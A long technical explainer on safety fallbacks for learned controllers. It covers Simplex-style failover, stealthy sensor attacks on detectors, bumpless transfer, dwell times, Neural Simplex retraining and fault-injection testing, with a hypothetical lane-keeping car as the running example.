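Halving the speed allows more than three times as many samples. The last figure in the table is unrealistically good, because real noise sometimes lasts longer than a second, but the trend is right. Slowing down when the score becomes suspicious gives the monitor time to make a better decision. This works as a precaution but is too slow for an emergency response, since braking from 20 to 10 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 2.5 s.

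A single threshold for all situations has to suit the worst one. A count of four everywhere causes needless failovers in the lane centre, where the car could have waited, while a count of seven everywhere makes the baseline take over too late near the edge. A count that depends on position avoids both problems. The false-failover rate is still high near the edge, but this matters little if the car is rarely there.

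The Simplex architecture sets the failover threshold on the system's state, at the edge of the recoverable set. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a delivery robot. A steering command that is accepted in the middle of the robot's path can trigger a failover near the path's edge.

Such a limit must still allow for measurement error. Suppose the invented car's estimate of h, the spare distance in its barrier function, has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 cm. If the car switches when the estimate reaches zero, it switches too late about half the time. Switching at 9 cm, or three standard deviations, reduces this to about one time in 740 but makes interventions earlier.

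Distance to danger can also trigger a warning to human operators. *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that alerts the operators of an industrial plant when an undetected attack would be feasible and the plant is close to an unsafe region. In simulation, the warning came well before an attack could do damage. Because the method doesn't need evidence that an attack has begun, it is useful against attackers who hide their activity.

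### An attacker who stays below the threshold

Unlike a random fault, an attacker can adapt to the threshold. Urbina and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the plant model, the detection test and its threshold, and who always keeps the score just below that threshold. The detection rate is then zero at every threshold, so the usual comparison of detections with false alarms is useless. They instead measure how far the attacker can move the plant per unit of time without raising an alarm, and plot this against the expected time between false alarms. If two detectors have the same expected time between false alarms, the better one lets the attacker move the plant less.

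One experiment used a tank in the water treatment plant. A controller closed the inlet when the level sensor read 0.8 m, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m. The attacker made the reading rise more slowly than the water, and a gap of 0.3 m was enough to cause an overflow. In 20 attacks that averaged 40 minutes, the test on single samples prevented an overflow only at very low thresholds, which produced many false alarms. CUSUM prevented an overflow with one false alarm about every 170 minutes.

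A single-sample test with threshold τ lets an attacker introduce an error of τ at every step, while CUSUM allows one larger jump and then only δ per step. A better model of the plant also slows the attack. When Urbina and colleagues attacked the acidity of the water, the attack eventually succeeded against all three models they tested, but it took more than five minutes to reach a damaging level against the best model and less than three against the two simpler ones.

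A car is much easier to attack. If an attacker controls the steering command and the test is a single-sample limit of 3 degrees, holding the error at 3 degrees takes the car out of the recoverable set in 1.2 s. Against the CUSUM described above, the attacker can make one jump of 10.5 degrees and then hold 1.5 degrees, which takes the car out of the set in about 1.6 s. CUSUM is better, but neither test protects the car. The limit on the car's position and drift has to do that, and it works only if the attacker can't also falsify the sensor it relies on.

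A drop in the number of alarms can reveal an attack. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) points out that a detector that normally raises occasional false alarms raises none when an attacker keeps every score below the threshold. An operator might notice the change, so a more careful attacker causes alarms at exactly the normal rate.

*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes a monitor that detects patterns that remain even then. Noise should be random, but an attacker who pushes a vehicle in one direction usually leaves some regularity. In simulations of a ground vehicle, the monitor applied two randomness tests to the last 100 samples. Each of the two attacks raised the alarm rate of one test and left the other unchanged, so the monitor needed both tests. A shorter window responded faster but missed some better-hidden attacks.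 In the invented car, 100 samples take 5 s, so this method could detect slow manipulation of a sensor but not an attack on the steering.

If an attacker can alter the monitor's inputs, its measured error rates become a poor guide to how well it will perform. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns learned control of mobile phone networks, notes that earlier guarantees assume a monitor's errors are absent or random. A monitor that randomly misses one fault in 1,000 still catches the other 999, but an attacker who has found a way to hide a fault can use that method every time.

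### An attacker who forces failovers

An attacker may also want to trigger the failover, because a stopped delivery robot is easier to rob and a few stopped cars can block a road. The attacker could make a car brake unnecessarily, without defeating the baseline, by putting markings on the road that make the scene look unfamiliar or by blinding a camera with a bright light.

A lower threshold restricts hidden attacks but makes it easier for an attacker to force a failover. The rule for weighing the harm of needless failovers also changes, because an attacker can choose the most harmful moment. If one in 10,000 random needless failovers leads to a crash, the rate may be far higher for failovers forced just before a blind bend. A persistence count, which requires several consecutive readings above the threshold, protects against a brief flash but not against a sticker that stays in view.

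The best defence against tampering is to make the strongest response depend on evidence that is hard to fake. Slowing down for an unfamiliar image, instead of failing over, limits the harm. The designer can also require confirmation from a second sensor of a different kind before a full failover, except after a clear hardware fault or a predicted exit, when waiting could use up the time budget. The operator should record where failovers happen, because several cars braking at the same place for no visible reason suggest tampering or a shared flaw.

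## Switching to the baseline and back

A failover takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can use up the margin that early detection saved. Suppose the invented car is driving straight along the lane centre when all three learned controllers start steering 10 degrees too far to the right. With a persistence count of three, the baseline takes over the steering 0.3 s later. If it immediately steers left as hard as it can, the car drifts 0.18 m in total.

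### Cutting off the suspect command

The decision module first stops the suspect command from reaching the steering. It can use the baseline's command instead, or freeze an earlier command for the one control period that the switch takes. With a count of three, the last three commands were all faulty, so the module must store enough past commands to freeze the one before the first exceedance.

A frozen command also doesn't adjust to the road. If the car enters a bend with a radius of 400 m while the steering is frozen straight ahead, it moves 0.5 m towards the edge within a second. The module should also block any further commands from the learned controllers. Otherwise, the steering motor may receive commands from both the learned controllers and the baseline, and alternate between them.

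### Starting the baseline without a jolt

Most baselines keep internal state that depends on past measurements. A lane keeper, for example, often contains an integrator, which adds up past errors so that the controller can cancel a steady push such as a crosswind. It may also contain a filter that estimates how fast the car is drifting. A standby baseline that has not kept this state up to date performs poorly when it first takes over.

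An integrator that runs while another controller steers keeps adding up an error it can't correct. Suppose the baseline's sensor places the lane centre 5 cm away from where the learned controllers place it, and the integrator adds 2 degrees of steering per second for each metre of error. After a minute, it has built up 6 degrees. At failover, the baseline would apply 1.2 m/s² of unneeded sideways acceleration, more than half of what it has available.

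Resetting the integrator to zero causes the opposite error. If a crosswind requires a steady 3 degrees, the baseline starts without it, and the wind accelerates the car sideways at 0.6 m/s² until the integrator catches up. A drift filter that starts from zero can be worse. If it takes 0.2 s to settle while the car drifts at 1.2 m/s, the car moves 0.24 m, which is all the room the baseline had left for a recovery starting at the lane centre.

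Engineers avoid these problems with bumpless transfer, which sets the standby's memory so that its first command matches the command already in use. Suppose the baseline computes

u = K × e + I,

where e is the error, K a fixed gain and I the integrator's value. Setting I = u_applied − K × e makes the baseline's first command equal to u_applied. Many designs do this continuously. While the baseline is on standby, it updates its integrator in every control period by

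I ← I + g × (u_applied − u),

so the gap between the two commands shrinks by a fraction g each time. The drift filter needs no such correction if it runs all the time on the baseline's own sensor.

This method assumes that the outgoing controller is healthy, but in a failover it usually isn't. With g = 0.2, the integrator would copy about half of the 10-degree error in three periods and 79 percent in seven. With g = 0.01, it would copy only 3 percent in three periods and 7 percent in seven, but would still follow a change in the wind within a minute. The baseline can also stop tracking at the first exceedance and restore the integrator's earlier value. A handover from a healthy controller needs neither precaution.

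### Limiting the jump and confirming the switch

Limiting how fast the command can change protects the machine from jolts. The pacemaker's sudden change of heart rate was such a jolt, and it led Ramakrishna and colleagues to blend their controllers. But the limit also delays the recovery. In the example, the baseline has to move the command from 10 degrees right to 10 degrees left.

| Largest change per control period | Time to reverse the steering | Total drift |
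|---|---|---|
| No limit | none | 0.18 m |
| 10 degrees | 0.1 s | 0.24 m |
| 2 degrees | 0.5 s | 0.56 m |

With a limit of 2 degrees, the car comes within 4 cm of leaving its lane. A limit that suits normal driving is therefore too strict for an emergency failover. The designer can use a loose limit when the baseline takes over and a strict one when control returns to the learned controller, because the switch back isn't urgent.

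Finally, the decision module has to confirm that the baseline is steering the car, because a switch in software shows only that the module has chosen the baseline. The steering motor should report which controller's command it last accepted, and the measured steering angle should start to follow the baseline's command within about 0.1 s. A gyroscope can then confirm that the car is turning. If the motor accepts the command but the wheels don't move, the fault is in the steering itself, and the car should brake because another steering controller can't help.

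### Google's cooling controller

Google's data centres were an early deployment of a learned controller with a conventional one as a backup. Gamble and Gao (2018) trace it to a 2016 system that recommended cooling settings to human operators, in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by around 40 percent, and by August 2018 the algorithm was running the cooling at several data centres by itself.

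According to ITWeb, the program read thousands of sensors every five minutes, and neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use. The program then chose actions that minimised energy use within safety constraints, and the data centre's local control system verified them. Operators could also leave AI control at any time, which returned the plant to its ordinary rule-based automation.

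The local system sat between the model and the machinery, like a Simplex decision module. Its task was easier than the invented car's because buildings warm up slowly, while the car travels 6 km in five minutes. DeepMind and Google later tested learned cooling control at two other facilities with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, and in 2022 reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent. Showing that the fallback works would require a record of failovers and what followed each one, because energy savings don't measure that.

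### How switching can destabilise two stable loops

After a failover, the learned controllers may be fit to drive again. But handing control back and forth can make a machine unstable even if each controller would stabilise it alone. The two stable loops whose average was unstable also show this:

A₁ = [[0.5, 3], [0, 0.5]] and A₂ = [[0.5, 0], [3, 0.5]].

Suppose the system applies the first loop for k control periods, then the second for k periods, and repeats. Over one full cycle, the state is multiplied by

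A₂ᵏA₁ᵏ = 0.25ᵏ × [[1, 6k], [6k, 1 + 36k²]].

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the growth factor per cycle, and it is very close to (2 + 36k²)/4ᵏ.

| Periods in each loop (k) | Time in each loop at 20 Hz | Growth factor per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 9.5 |
| 2 | 0.10 s | 9.1 |
| 3 | 0.15 s | 5.1 |
| 4 | 0.20 s | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.30 s | 0.32 |

Each loop enlarges some disturbances before shrinking them. Fast switching interrupts the shrinking and passes the enlarged disturbance to the other loop, which enlarges it again. With five periods in each loop, the shrinking outweighs the growth, so the dwell time, the minimum time a controller must stay active, is five periods here. Irregular switching is also stable if every stay lasts at least that long, because longer stays make every entry of the matrices smaller.

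A general bound needs only two numbers. Suppose that under each controller, without disturbances, the size of the state after t periods is at most

κ × ρᵗ × (its size at the start).

Here κ is at least 1 and describes how much the loop can enlarge a disturbance at first, while ρ is between 0 and 1 and describes how fast the disturbance then dies away. After a stay of τ periods, the state is at most κρ^τ times as large as it was at the last switch. It shrinks from one switch to the next if κρ^τ is below 1, which means

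τ > log κ / log(1/ρ).

Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, prove that this dwell time also keeps the state bounded for non-linear plants with bounded disturbances. In the example, two valid choices of constants give different dwell times: ρ = 0.6 and κ = 12.1 give τ > 4.9, or five periods, while ρ = 0.8 and κ = 4.72 give seven. It is therefore worth trying several values of ρ before accepting a long dwell time.

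A safety system can't apply the same dwell time to both controllers, because failover must not be delayed. If a failover can end the learned controller's turn after a single period, the baseline has to stay in control for seven periods in this example instead of five. The growth factor is then 0.99 per cycle, compared with 1.7 for six periods. This calculation assumes that the learned loop is stable and that its matrix is known. If nobody has verified the learned controller, safety depends on checking every period that the car is still in the recoverable set. The dwell time then only limits how often the car switches controllers.

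### When to return control

The simplest policy is never to return control to the learned controller. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the traditional Simplex design follows this policy, although some early versions let a person re-enable the learned controller. Other designs return control automatically, either after a dwell time or when the state is well inside the recoverable set.

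| Policy | After a false failover | After a failover caused by a lasting fault |
|---|---|---|
| Never return | the baseline finishes the trip or stops the car | the fault can't recur |
| Return after human reset | the car waits for a person | the person may reset it without finding the cause |
| Return after a dwell time | the car resumes after a fixed delay | the car fails over again after each return |
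| Return when well inside the recoverable set | the car resumes once it has recovered | the car fails over again, possibly sooner |

False failovers are more disruptive when the switch to the baseline is permanent. With a persistence count of seven and noise that comes in runs, the hypothetical car has one false failover every 1.8 hours, so a permanent switch would usually end a long trip early. If the car instead returned control to the learned controllers after 12.45 s, the baseline would drive for only about 7 s in every hour.

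Jäger and colleagues (2025) set that dwell time for their delivery robot by simulating the baseline from almost 12,000 starting states on 100 random paths. They took the longest time the baseline needed to settle on the path from any state in its safe region. The decision module returned control only if this time had passed and the predicted next state was in the safe region.

The rule was too cautious for a track with sharp corners. On its own, the learned controller averaged 0.73 m/s but strayed up to 1.38 m from the path, beyond the 1 m limit. Simplex kept the largest error to 0.71 m, but the average speed fell to 0.492 m/s, so the learned controller added almost no speed over the baseline's 0.490 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers 6.2 m in 12.45 s, and the straight sections were only 7.5 and 10 m long, so the robot was never far from the next corner when the learned controller took over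 again. Jäger and colleagues suggest using an average dwell time, which allows a few quick switches if the average time between switches is long enough.

A return rule based on position needs hysteresis, meaning a stricter limit for returning to the learned controller than for failing over to the baseline. With a single limit, small fluctuations around it would switch control back and forth repeatedly. A thermostat avoids the same problem by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

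The invented car fails over when its estimated spare distance h falls to 9 cm, and the estimate has a random error of about 3 cm. If the car also returned control to the learned controller at 9 cm, noise alone could make it switch several times a second. Hysteresis prevents this by setting the return threshold higher. Returning at 40 cm leaves a gap of 31 cm, about ten times the typical error. The gap does not fix a persistent fault, and a learned controller that still steered 10 degrees the wrong way would use it up in 0.4 s.

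The return rule should also match the reason for the failover. If the monitor triggered it because the road was unfamiliar, the car's position in the lane doesn't show that the road has become familiar, so the monitor's score should also have stayed low for some time. After a clear hardware fault, the learned controllers should stay off until someone has repaired the hardware. For other causes, the car can return control to them automatically once or twice per trip and then require a human reset.

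### Neural Simplex

Phan and colleagues designed Neural Simplex to return control to the learned controller and make the next failover less likely. It retrains the learned controller while the baseline is in control. They kept the usual Simplex rule for failover and proposed two conditions for switching back.

One condition for returning control is that the decision module simulates the learned controller and a model of the plant for T steps and finds that no failover would occur. This accounts for how the controller would behave, but the simulation must also produce the controller's input at each step. That is easy if the input is a few numbers, as in Phan and colleagues' tests. For the invented car, the program would have to generate realistic camera images.

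The other condition returns control when the state is far enough from the failover boundary. (The paper's general formula uses the largest distance to a state that would cause a failover, but only the smallest distance ensures this separation. The rule in the paper's experiment uses the smallest.) In both cases, the failover check still applies at the next step, so a poorly chosen return condition causes extra switching but doesn't weaken the safety guarantee.

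While the baseline is in control, the learned controller keeps computing commands that are not sent to the machine, an arrangement engineers call shadow mode. At each step, the program simulates the effect of the computed command and stores the state, the command, the simulated next state and a reward. The reward is a large negative number if the command would have left the recoverable set, and otherwise measures performance. A reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the controller. Phan and colleagues decided against training the controller to copy the baseline, because it would also copy the baseline's poor performance.

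One experiment tested whether unsafe commands are worth learning from, using a simulated pendulum on a cart. Some controllers were trained with every unsafe command replaced by a safe one, and others with the unsafe command kept and penalised. The controllers trained only on safe commands never saw the penalty, so they had no way of learning where the boundary was. In 1,000 test runs, they always ended up proposing an unsafe command, while the others never did.

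The main case study was a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. It drove at up to 0.8 m/s, and its baseline braked to a stop, turned to a safe heading and moved on. At full speed, failover occurred when the nearest obstacle was less than 0.41 m away, and the learned controller regained control only when it was at least 0.81 m away. The 0.4 m difference is the distance the rover covers in five control steps at top speed.

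Phan and colleagues also used a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its baseline turned the insulin pump off, because no command can take back a dose that is too large. They deliberately undertrained the controllers for the pancreas and the pendulum. The last two columns of the table show how many of 1,000 test runs reached the failover condition with the learned controller running alone.

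| Case study | Runs with a failover during retraining | Test runs before retraining | Test runs after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 456 of 10,000 | 100 | 8 |
| Artificial pancreas | 250 of the first 400, none of the next 9,600 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 28 of 2,000 | 976 | 0 |

After about 71,000 updates, the retrained rover also reached its target more often, in 970 runs instead of 865. Continuing the original training for 3 million updates was much less effective, with 78 failovers and the target reached in 879 runs. Retraining concentrates on states near the failover boundary, where the controller makes its most serious mistakes.

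The rover result is the most informative of the three, because the other two controllers had obvious room for improvement. The pancreas figures are hard to reconcile. The paper reports 61 updates, but 250 runs had a failover, and its method makes at least one update per failover. All the tests were simulations, and the rover's obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing.

Retraining causes further problems in a system with several learned controllers. If all three learn from the same failovers, they become more alike, and more of their failures may have a common cause. The monitor also needs a new threshold after each retraining. And if a faulty camera caused the failover, the retraining would use corrupted images. A cautious designer would collect the data in shadow mode, then retrain and test the controllers before the next trip.

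### A fallback for controllers without enough data

Two methods from 2026 are designed to minimise a penalty for switching while keeping the machine stable. Their measure of success is regret, which is how much worse they perform than a benchmark that had more information.

*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) studies a system that passes through a sequence of modes, such as a patient who receives one treatment after another. Each mode has its own linear dynamics, which the control program doesn't know, and a known penalty, the weighted sum of the squares of the state and the command. The program learns which mode comes next only when it enters the current one, and then decides which controller to use and how long to stay.

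The method assumes that the program can measure the full state, that the noise averages to zero with a known variance, and that a fairly accurate first estimate of each mode's dynamics exists. It also needs a known stabilising controller for every mode, which serves as the baseline. On entering a mode, the program uses the learned controller only if

(n + c)^(1/2 − ζ) ≥ log(2dt/δ).

Here n is the number of steps spent in this mode so far, t is the total number of steps, d is the number of state variables and δ is a small permitted probability of error. The constant c depends on the mode, and ζ, between 0 and ½, sets how quickly the program reduces the random variation it adds to its commands to learn. If the condition fails, the program uses the known stabilising controller for the whole stay in this mode. If it holds, the learned controller is stabilising with probability at least 1 − 3δ.

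The dwell time has the same structure as the general bound:

τ ≥ [log r₁ + log r₂ + log(1/α)] / log(1/(1 − η)).

The ratios r₁ and r₂ measure how much the current and next loops can enlarge a disturbance, and η measures how fast the current loop reduces it. The designer wants the squared size of the state to shrink by the factor α between switches, apart from noise. With r₁ = 4, r₂ = 2, α = 0.5 and η = 0.2, the machine must stay in the current loop for 13 periods.

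Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues measure their program's regret against a program that knows the dynamics. For S switches among M modes, the regret grows no faster than M^(1/4) × S^(3/4) plus the number of "malignant" switches, ignoring logarithms. A switch is malignant if the new mode is harder to control than the old one from at least one state. Without such switches, the bound on regret per switch would halve whenever the number of switches grew sixteenfold. But if a machine keeps alternating between two different modes, at least every other switch is malignant, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of switches and no longer guarantees that the regret per switch shrinks toward zero.

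These results have mathematical support, but the main text contains no experiments. The test for using the learned controller measures the amount of data, not whether there are faults, so a controller that has passed it could remain in control after a sensor breaks. The method protects against a controller that has learned too little, but detecting a failure still requires a monitor.

### Choosing among controllers with Hedge

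Nakamura and colleagues' method repeatedly chooses among N controllers while the costs change. They assume that the program has the plant's equations and measures its full state, that disturbances are bounded, and that the cost of each step becomes known afterwards. Every candidate must also stabilise the plant, with the same κ and ρ for all candidates, and the effect of its starting state must fade at a known rate.

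After each step, the program works out the disturbance that must have occurred and replays it for every candidate. It therefore knows what each controller would have cost if it had been in charge from the start. An algorithm called Hedge then gives each controller a weight proportional to

exp(−η × total cost so far),

where η is now a learning rate. With η = 0.1 and total costs of 20 and 30, two controllers have weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The program chooses a controller at random with these probabilities.

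Drawing a new controller at every step would cause constant switching. The program therefore keeps the current controller unless its weight has fallen, in which case it switches with a probability equal to the relative fall. A dwell-time filter then ignores any change that comes fewer than τ steps after the last switch.

Over T steps, regret relative to the best single controller grows no faster than √(T log N). Running four times as long therefore halves the bound on regret per step. Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on a simulated plant with four stabilising controllers. With κ = 5.2 and ρ = 0.78, the dwell time is seven steps. Alternating between two of the controllers at every step multiplies the state by about 1.18 per cycle.

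With randomly changing costs, the method did much better than an earlier one that receives only the cost of the controller in use, but removing the filter made little difference. With costs designed to encourage switching between the two incompatible controllers, removing the filter made both the state and the regret much larger. The filter protects against unfavourable cases that may be rare in ordinary use.

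The guarantee is also loose. With these values, the proven limit on the size of the state is about 289, although no disturbance exceeds 0.2. A designer who must keep a car within 0.6 m can't use that limit. The method also requires every candidate to be stabilising, which nobody has shown for a learned controller, so it is better suited to choosing among verified baselines than between a learned controller and a baseline. In the invented car, failover would also have to override the filter, because waiting seven periods takes 0.35 s of a 0.55 s budget.

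### Modes between full operation and a stop

A system that can only drive normally or stop has to treat every doubt as an emergency or ignore it. Intermediate modes allow milder responses. Jäger and colleagues' baseline, for example, keeps following the path at no more than 0.5 m/s, half the robot's top speed. The invented car could have four modes.

| Mode | Who drives | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
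| Full operation | learned controllers, up to 20 m/s | no warnings |
| Reduced speed | learned controllers, up to 10 m/s, no lane changes | an unfamiliar road, or the loss of one controller |
| Baseline driving | baseline, up to 10 m/s, to the next safe stopping place | lasting disagreement between the learned controllers |
| Immediate stop | baseline, braking in its lane | a fault in the baseline's own sensor or a blocked road |

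After losing one of its three controllers, the car can still drive but can't outvote a second faulty one. Slowing to 10 m/s partly compensates, because the car stops in 12.5 m instead of 50 m and the monitor has more than twice as long to respond to a steering fault.

Each mode needs its own recoverable set and its own rules for entering and leaving. Four modes give the designer twelve possible switches to analyse. The designer can reduce this to nine by letting the car drop any number of levels at once but return only one level at a time, after a dwell time at each. The reduced-speed mode also needs a time limit, because a car at 10 m/s on a fast road is a hazard to the traffic behind it. If the warning hasn't cleared by the next exit, the car should leave the road there.

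## Testing how performance degrades when components fail

Each of the car's fallback modes relies on some parts still working. Fault injection tests these modes by deliberately causing component failures, in simulation or on hardware, and recording how the car responds. A good test shows how fast performance falls as a fault gets worse, and whether better fault detection or a better baseline controller would improve performance more.

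### Listing the faults

In *AVFI*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) sorted the faults of a learned driving agent into four classes. Data faults change what the sensors report, and hardware faults flip bits or make them stick. Timing faults delay, lose or reorder messages, and machine learning faults add noise to the network's weights. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) provides a taxonomy of faults in several types of sensors that observe the surroundings, and an open-source toolkit that adds faults to recorded driving data.

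A redundant system has other parts that can fail, including the ones meant to protect it. A list for the invented car could start as follows.

| Component | Faults to inject |
|---|---|
| Camera and other sensors | frozen image, dropped frames, delay, dirt, shifted mount |
| One learned controller | silence, late commands, stuck value, reversed or offset command |
| All learned controllers | the same offset in all three, an unfamiliar road |
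| Voter | output stuck on one controller, healthy controller excluded |
| Monitor | score stuck at a healthy value, score stuck high, late score |
| Decision module | failure to switch, return to the learned controllers too early |
| Baseline | blinded sensor, wrong integrator value, no command |
| Steering and brakes | jammed, slow or weakened response |

The tester then chooses when each fault begins, how long it lasts and how severe it is. Some durations should be close to the system's time limits. For example, if the persistence count is seven, the tester could include a repeating fault that lasts six samples each time.

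### Choosing the moment of onset

A fault that does nothing on an empty road can cause a crash when another car has just cut in. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes DriveFI, a tool that searches for such moments. It computes the car's spare distance, which is how far the car can travel before hitting something minus how far it needs to stop. A Bayesian network, which links the driving software's variables by probabilities, then predicts what the car's next state would be if a fault changed one of them. DriveFI selects the faults that it predicts would reduce a positive spare distance to zero or less. In one case, a car cutting in had reduced the spare distance from 20 m to 2 m, and raising the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment caused a crash.

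Jha and colleagues used the fault-injection tool DriveFI on driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. DriveFI picked 561 critical faults from a list of 98,400 in under four hours, whereas simulating the whole list would have taken 615 days. Of the 561 faults, 460 proved hazardous. They all occurred in 68 of the 7,200 recorded scenes, so a scene chosen at random would have had less than a 1 percent chance of being one of the 68.

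They also report that 5,000 random injections over several weeks found no hazard. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the search, because the random tests seem to have been mostly single-bit flips, fewer than 2 percent of which led to a wrong actuator command. If the testers had drawn 5,000 faults at random from the list of 98,400, they should have found at least 23 hazards.

Engineers can also choose when a fault starts by reasoning about hazards. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) tests this method on openpilot, a driving program used in some cars, and compares it with random injection. Testers need both methods, because choosing start times by hazard finds failures quickly, but estimating how common failures are requires random start times drawn to match real driving.

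### Pairs of faults and hidden faults

Testing 20 faults one at a time, each at four onsets, three durations and five severities, would take 1,200 runs. Testing every pair of faults in every combination of those settings would take 684,000. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) assumes 12 minutes per run for a test rig with real driving hardware, and at that speed the pairs would take about 16 years. A more practical plan is to test single faults first, then pair them only at the severities where each began to do harm.

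The most important pairs of faults to test are a fault in the voter, monitor, decision module or baseline followed by a fault in the learned controllers. For example, if the monitor's score sticks at a healthy value, the car drives normally until a controller fails, so a run with only the monitor fault counts as a success. Tests of single faults in these parts should therefore check whether the car reports the fault, as well as whether it stays in its lane.

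The baseline's availability also depends on how long a fault can stay hidden. Suppose its sensor fails unnoticed once in 10,000 hours on average, and a workshop checks it every 100 hours. A failure will go undetected for 50 hours on average, so the baseline is unavailable about 0.5 percent of the time. A self-test before every one-hour trip would reduce this to 0.005 percent.

Many experiments leave these faults out. For example, Bansal and colleagues assume that every sensor works when they evaluate Synergistic Simplex, so their results don't cover what happens when the baseline's laser scanner is blinded.

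### What to measure

No single number describes how a system degrades. The main measures are as follows.

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Safety violations | share of runs in which the car leaves its lane or hits something |
| Task performance | share of trips completed and average speed, at each fault severity |
| Time to failover | from the onset of the fault until the baseline's command moves the steering |
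| Time to a safe state | from the onset until the car stands still or drives steadily under the baseline |
| False failovers | number per hour in runs without faults |
| Missed failovers | share of harmful faults with no failover in time |
| Time in fallback | share of driving time under the baseline |
| Recovery | share of temporary faults after which the learned controllers resume control and keep it |

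Tests should measure both safety and task performance, because a car that never moves commits no violations but also completes no trips. *AVFI* combines the share of missions completed with traffic violations and accidents per kilometre. It also records the time between an injected fault and the first violation, which is how long the system has to detect the fault and respond.

The average time to failover can be misleading because it leaves out the runs in which failover never happened. If nine out of ten faults lead to a failover after 0.3 s and the tenth leads to none, the average is still 0.3 s. The share of faults handled within the time available is a more useful measure, and here it is 90 percent if 0.3 s is fast enough.

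### Why an average can hide a cliff

Performance can stay level as a fault gets worse and then collapse. After a 10-degree steering error, for example, the invented car stays in its lane only if the baseline starts steering within about 0.55 s. If a tester runs delays of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 s equally often, the average violation rate is 20 percent, although the car leaves its lane in every run at 0.6 s and in none of the others. The tester should plot results against severity and add runs between the last safe value and the first unsafe one.

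In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated a car crossing a junction through traffic that had the right of way, in 8,695 runs without faults and 9,661 with them. They introduced the faults by altering the list of vehicles that the car's control program received, rather than by damaging a sensor. The faults tripled the odds of a collision overall, and leaving vehicles off the list raised them by a factor of 5.2.

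Delaying the information by 0.58 s tripled the odds, but a 0.29 s delay caused no detectable increase. The shorter delay could still be harmful, because its 95 percent confidence interval, 0.20 to 1.55, allows for an increase of up to 55 percent. Pooling the two delays gave a factor of 1.8, which describes neither accurately. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while rotating them to the left had no detectable effect, probably because of the direction of the traffic.

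In runs meant to test permanent faults, the program decided once, at the start, whether to inject the fault, with a probability between 1 and 50 percent. Many of these runs therefore apparently contained no fault, which makes the faults look less dangerous in the overall figures. Testers should record whether each fault occurred and analyse the runs with faults separately. The experiment also covered only one junction and used the simulator's true positions instead of a trained perception network.

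Yuan and Kurdahi report tests of learned driving software running on real embedded computers, with a simulator supplying the road and the camera images. One system had a learned perception module and planner followed by a classical controller. The table shows how often it completed its task when the test rig dropped some camera frames. The average in the last column is calculated from the other three.

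| Frames dropped | Following a vehicle | Sharp bend | Overtaking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% | 95.6% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% | 89.3% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% | 79.2% |

With a tenth of the frames missing, the average success rate was still 79 percent, but overtaking failed almost half the time. A designer could forbid overtaking when frames go missing but let the car keep following traffic. PilotNet, a network that steers directly from the camera image, did somewhat better on sharp bends, where its success rate fell from 98 to 85 percent.

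They also flipped bits in the software's three stages. Errors in the control stage did the most harm and errors in the perception stage did the least, because the control stage acts directly on the vehicle and nothing after it can correct a mistake. In the invented car, the voter and the decision module also have nothing after them to correct a mistake, so they deserve a large share of the tests.

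*FaultGene* mainly aims to have a language model write the test scenarios. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that this cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per fault type. The generated tests ranked the tasks in much the same order as the hand-made ones, but the success rate for overtaking with a tenth of the frames missing was 62 percent in the generated tests and 55 percent in the hand-made ones. The generated tests are therefore more useful for finding weak spots than for measuring how severe they are.

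### Separating detection from recovery

When the full system fails a test, the monitor may have been too slow or the baseline too weak. A comparison of four arms helps to distinguish these causes:

- the learned controllers alone
- the baseline alone
- the full system
- the full system with a perfect failure detector.

The tester can build the perfect detector in simulation, where the time of each fault is known. This detector triggers a failover when the fault begins, but only in runs that ended in a violation under the learned controllers alone. All four arms should use the same roads, traffic and faults so the tester can compare them run by run.

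The table gives invented results for the car, as violations per 1,000 runs.

| Injected fault | Learned alone | Baseline alone | Full system | Perfect detector | Lost to detection | Left after perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three controllers steer 10 degrees too far right | 900 | 10 | 200 | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| The camera image freezes | 400 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| A tyre bursts | 300 | 250 | 280 | 260 | 20 | 260 |

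For the steering fault, perfect detection would prevent 160 of the 200 violations, so the designer should improve the monitor. Of the 40 that would remain, the baseline would have 10 even if it drove from the start. The other 30 come from the handover, for example because the car was already drifting when the baseline took control. After a burst tyre, even a perfect monitor would prevent only 20 of 280 violations. The baseline can't control the damaged car, so it needs a different steering law or a lower speed limit.

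Every failover in a run without faults is false, so these runs show how much false failovers reduce performance. If the learned controllers alone average 19 m/s and the full system averages 18 m/s, false failovers reduce average speed by 1 m/s.

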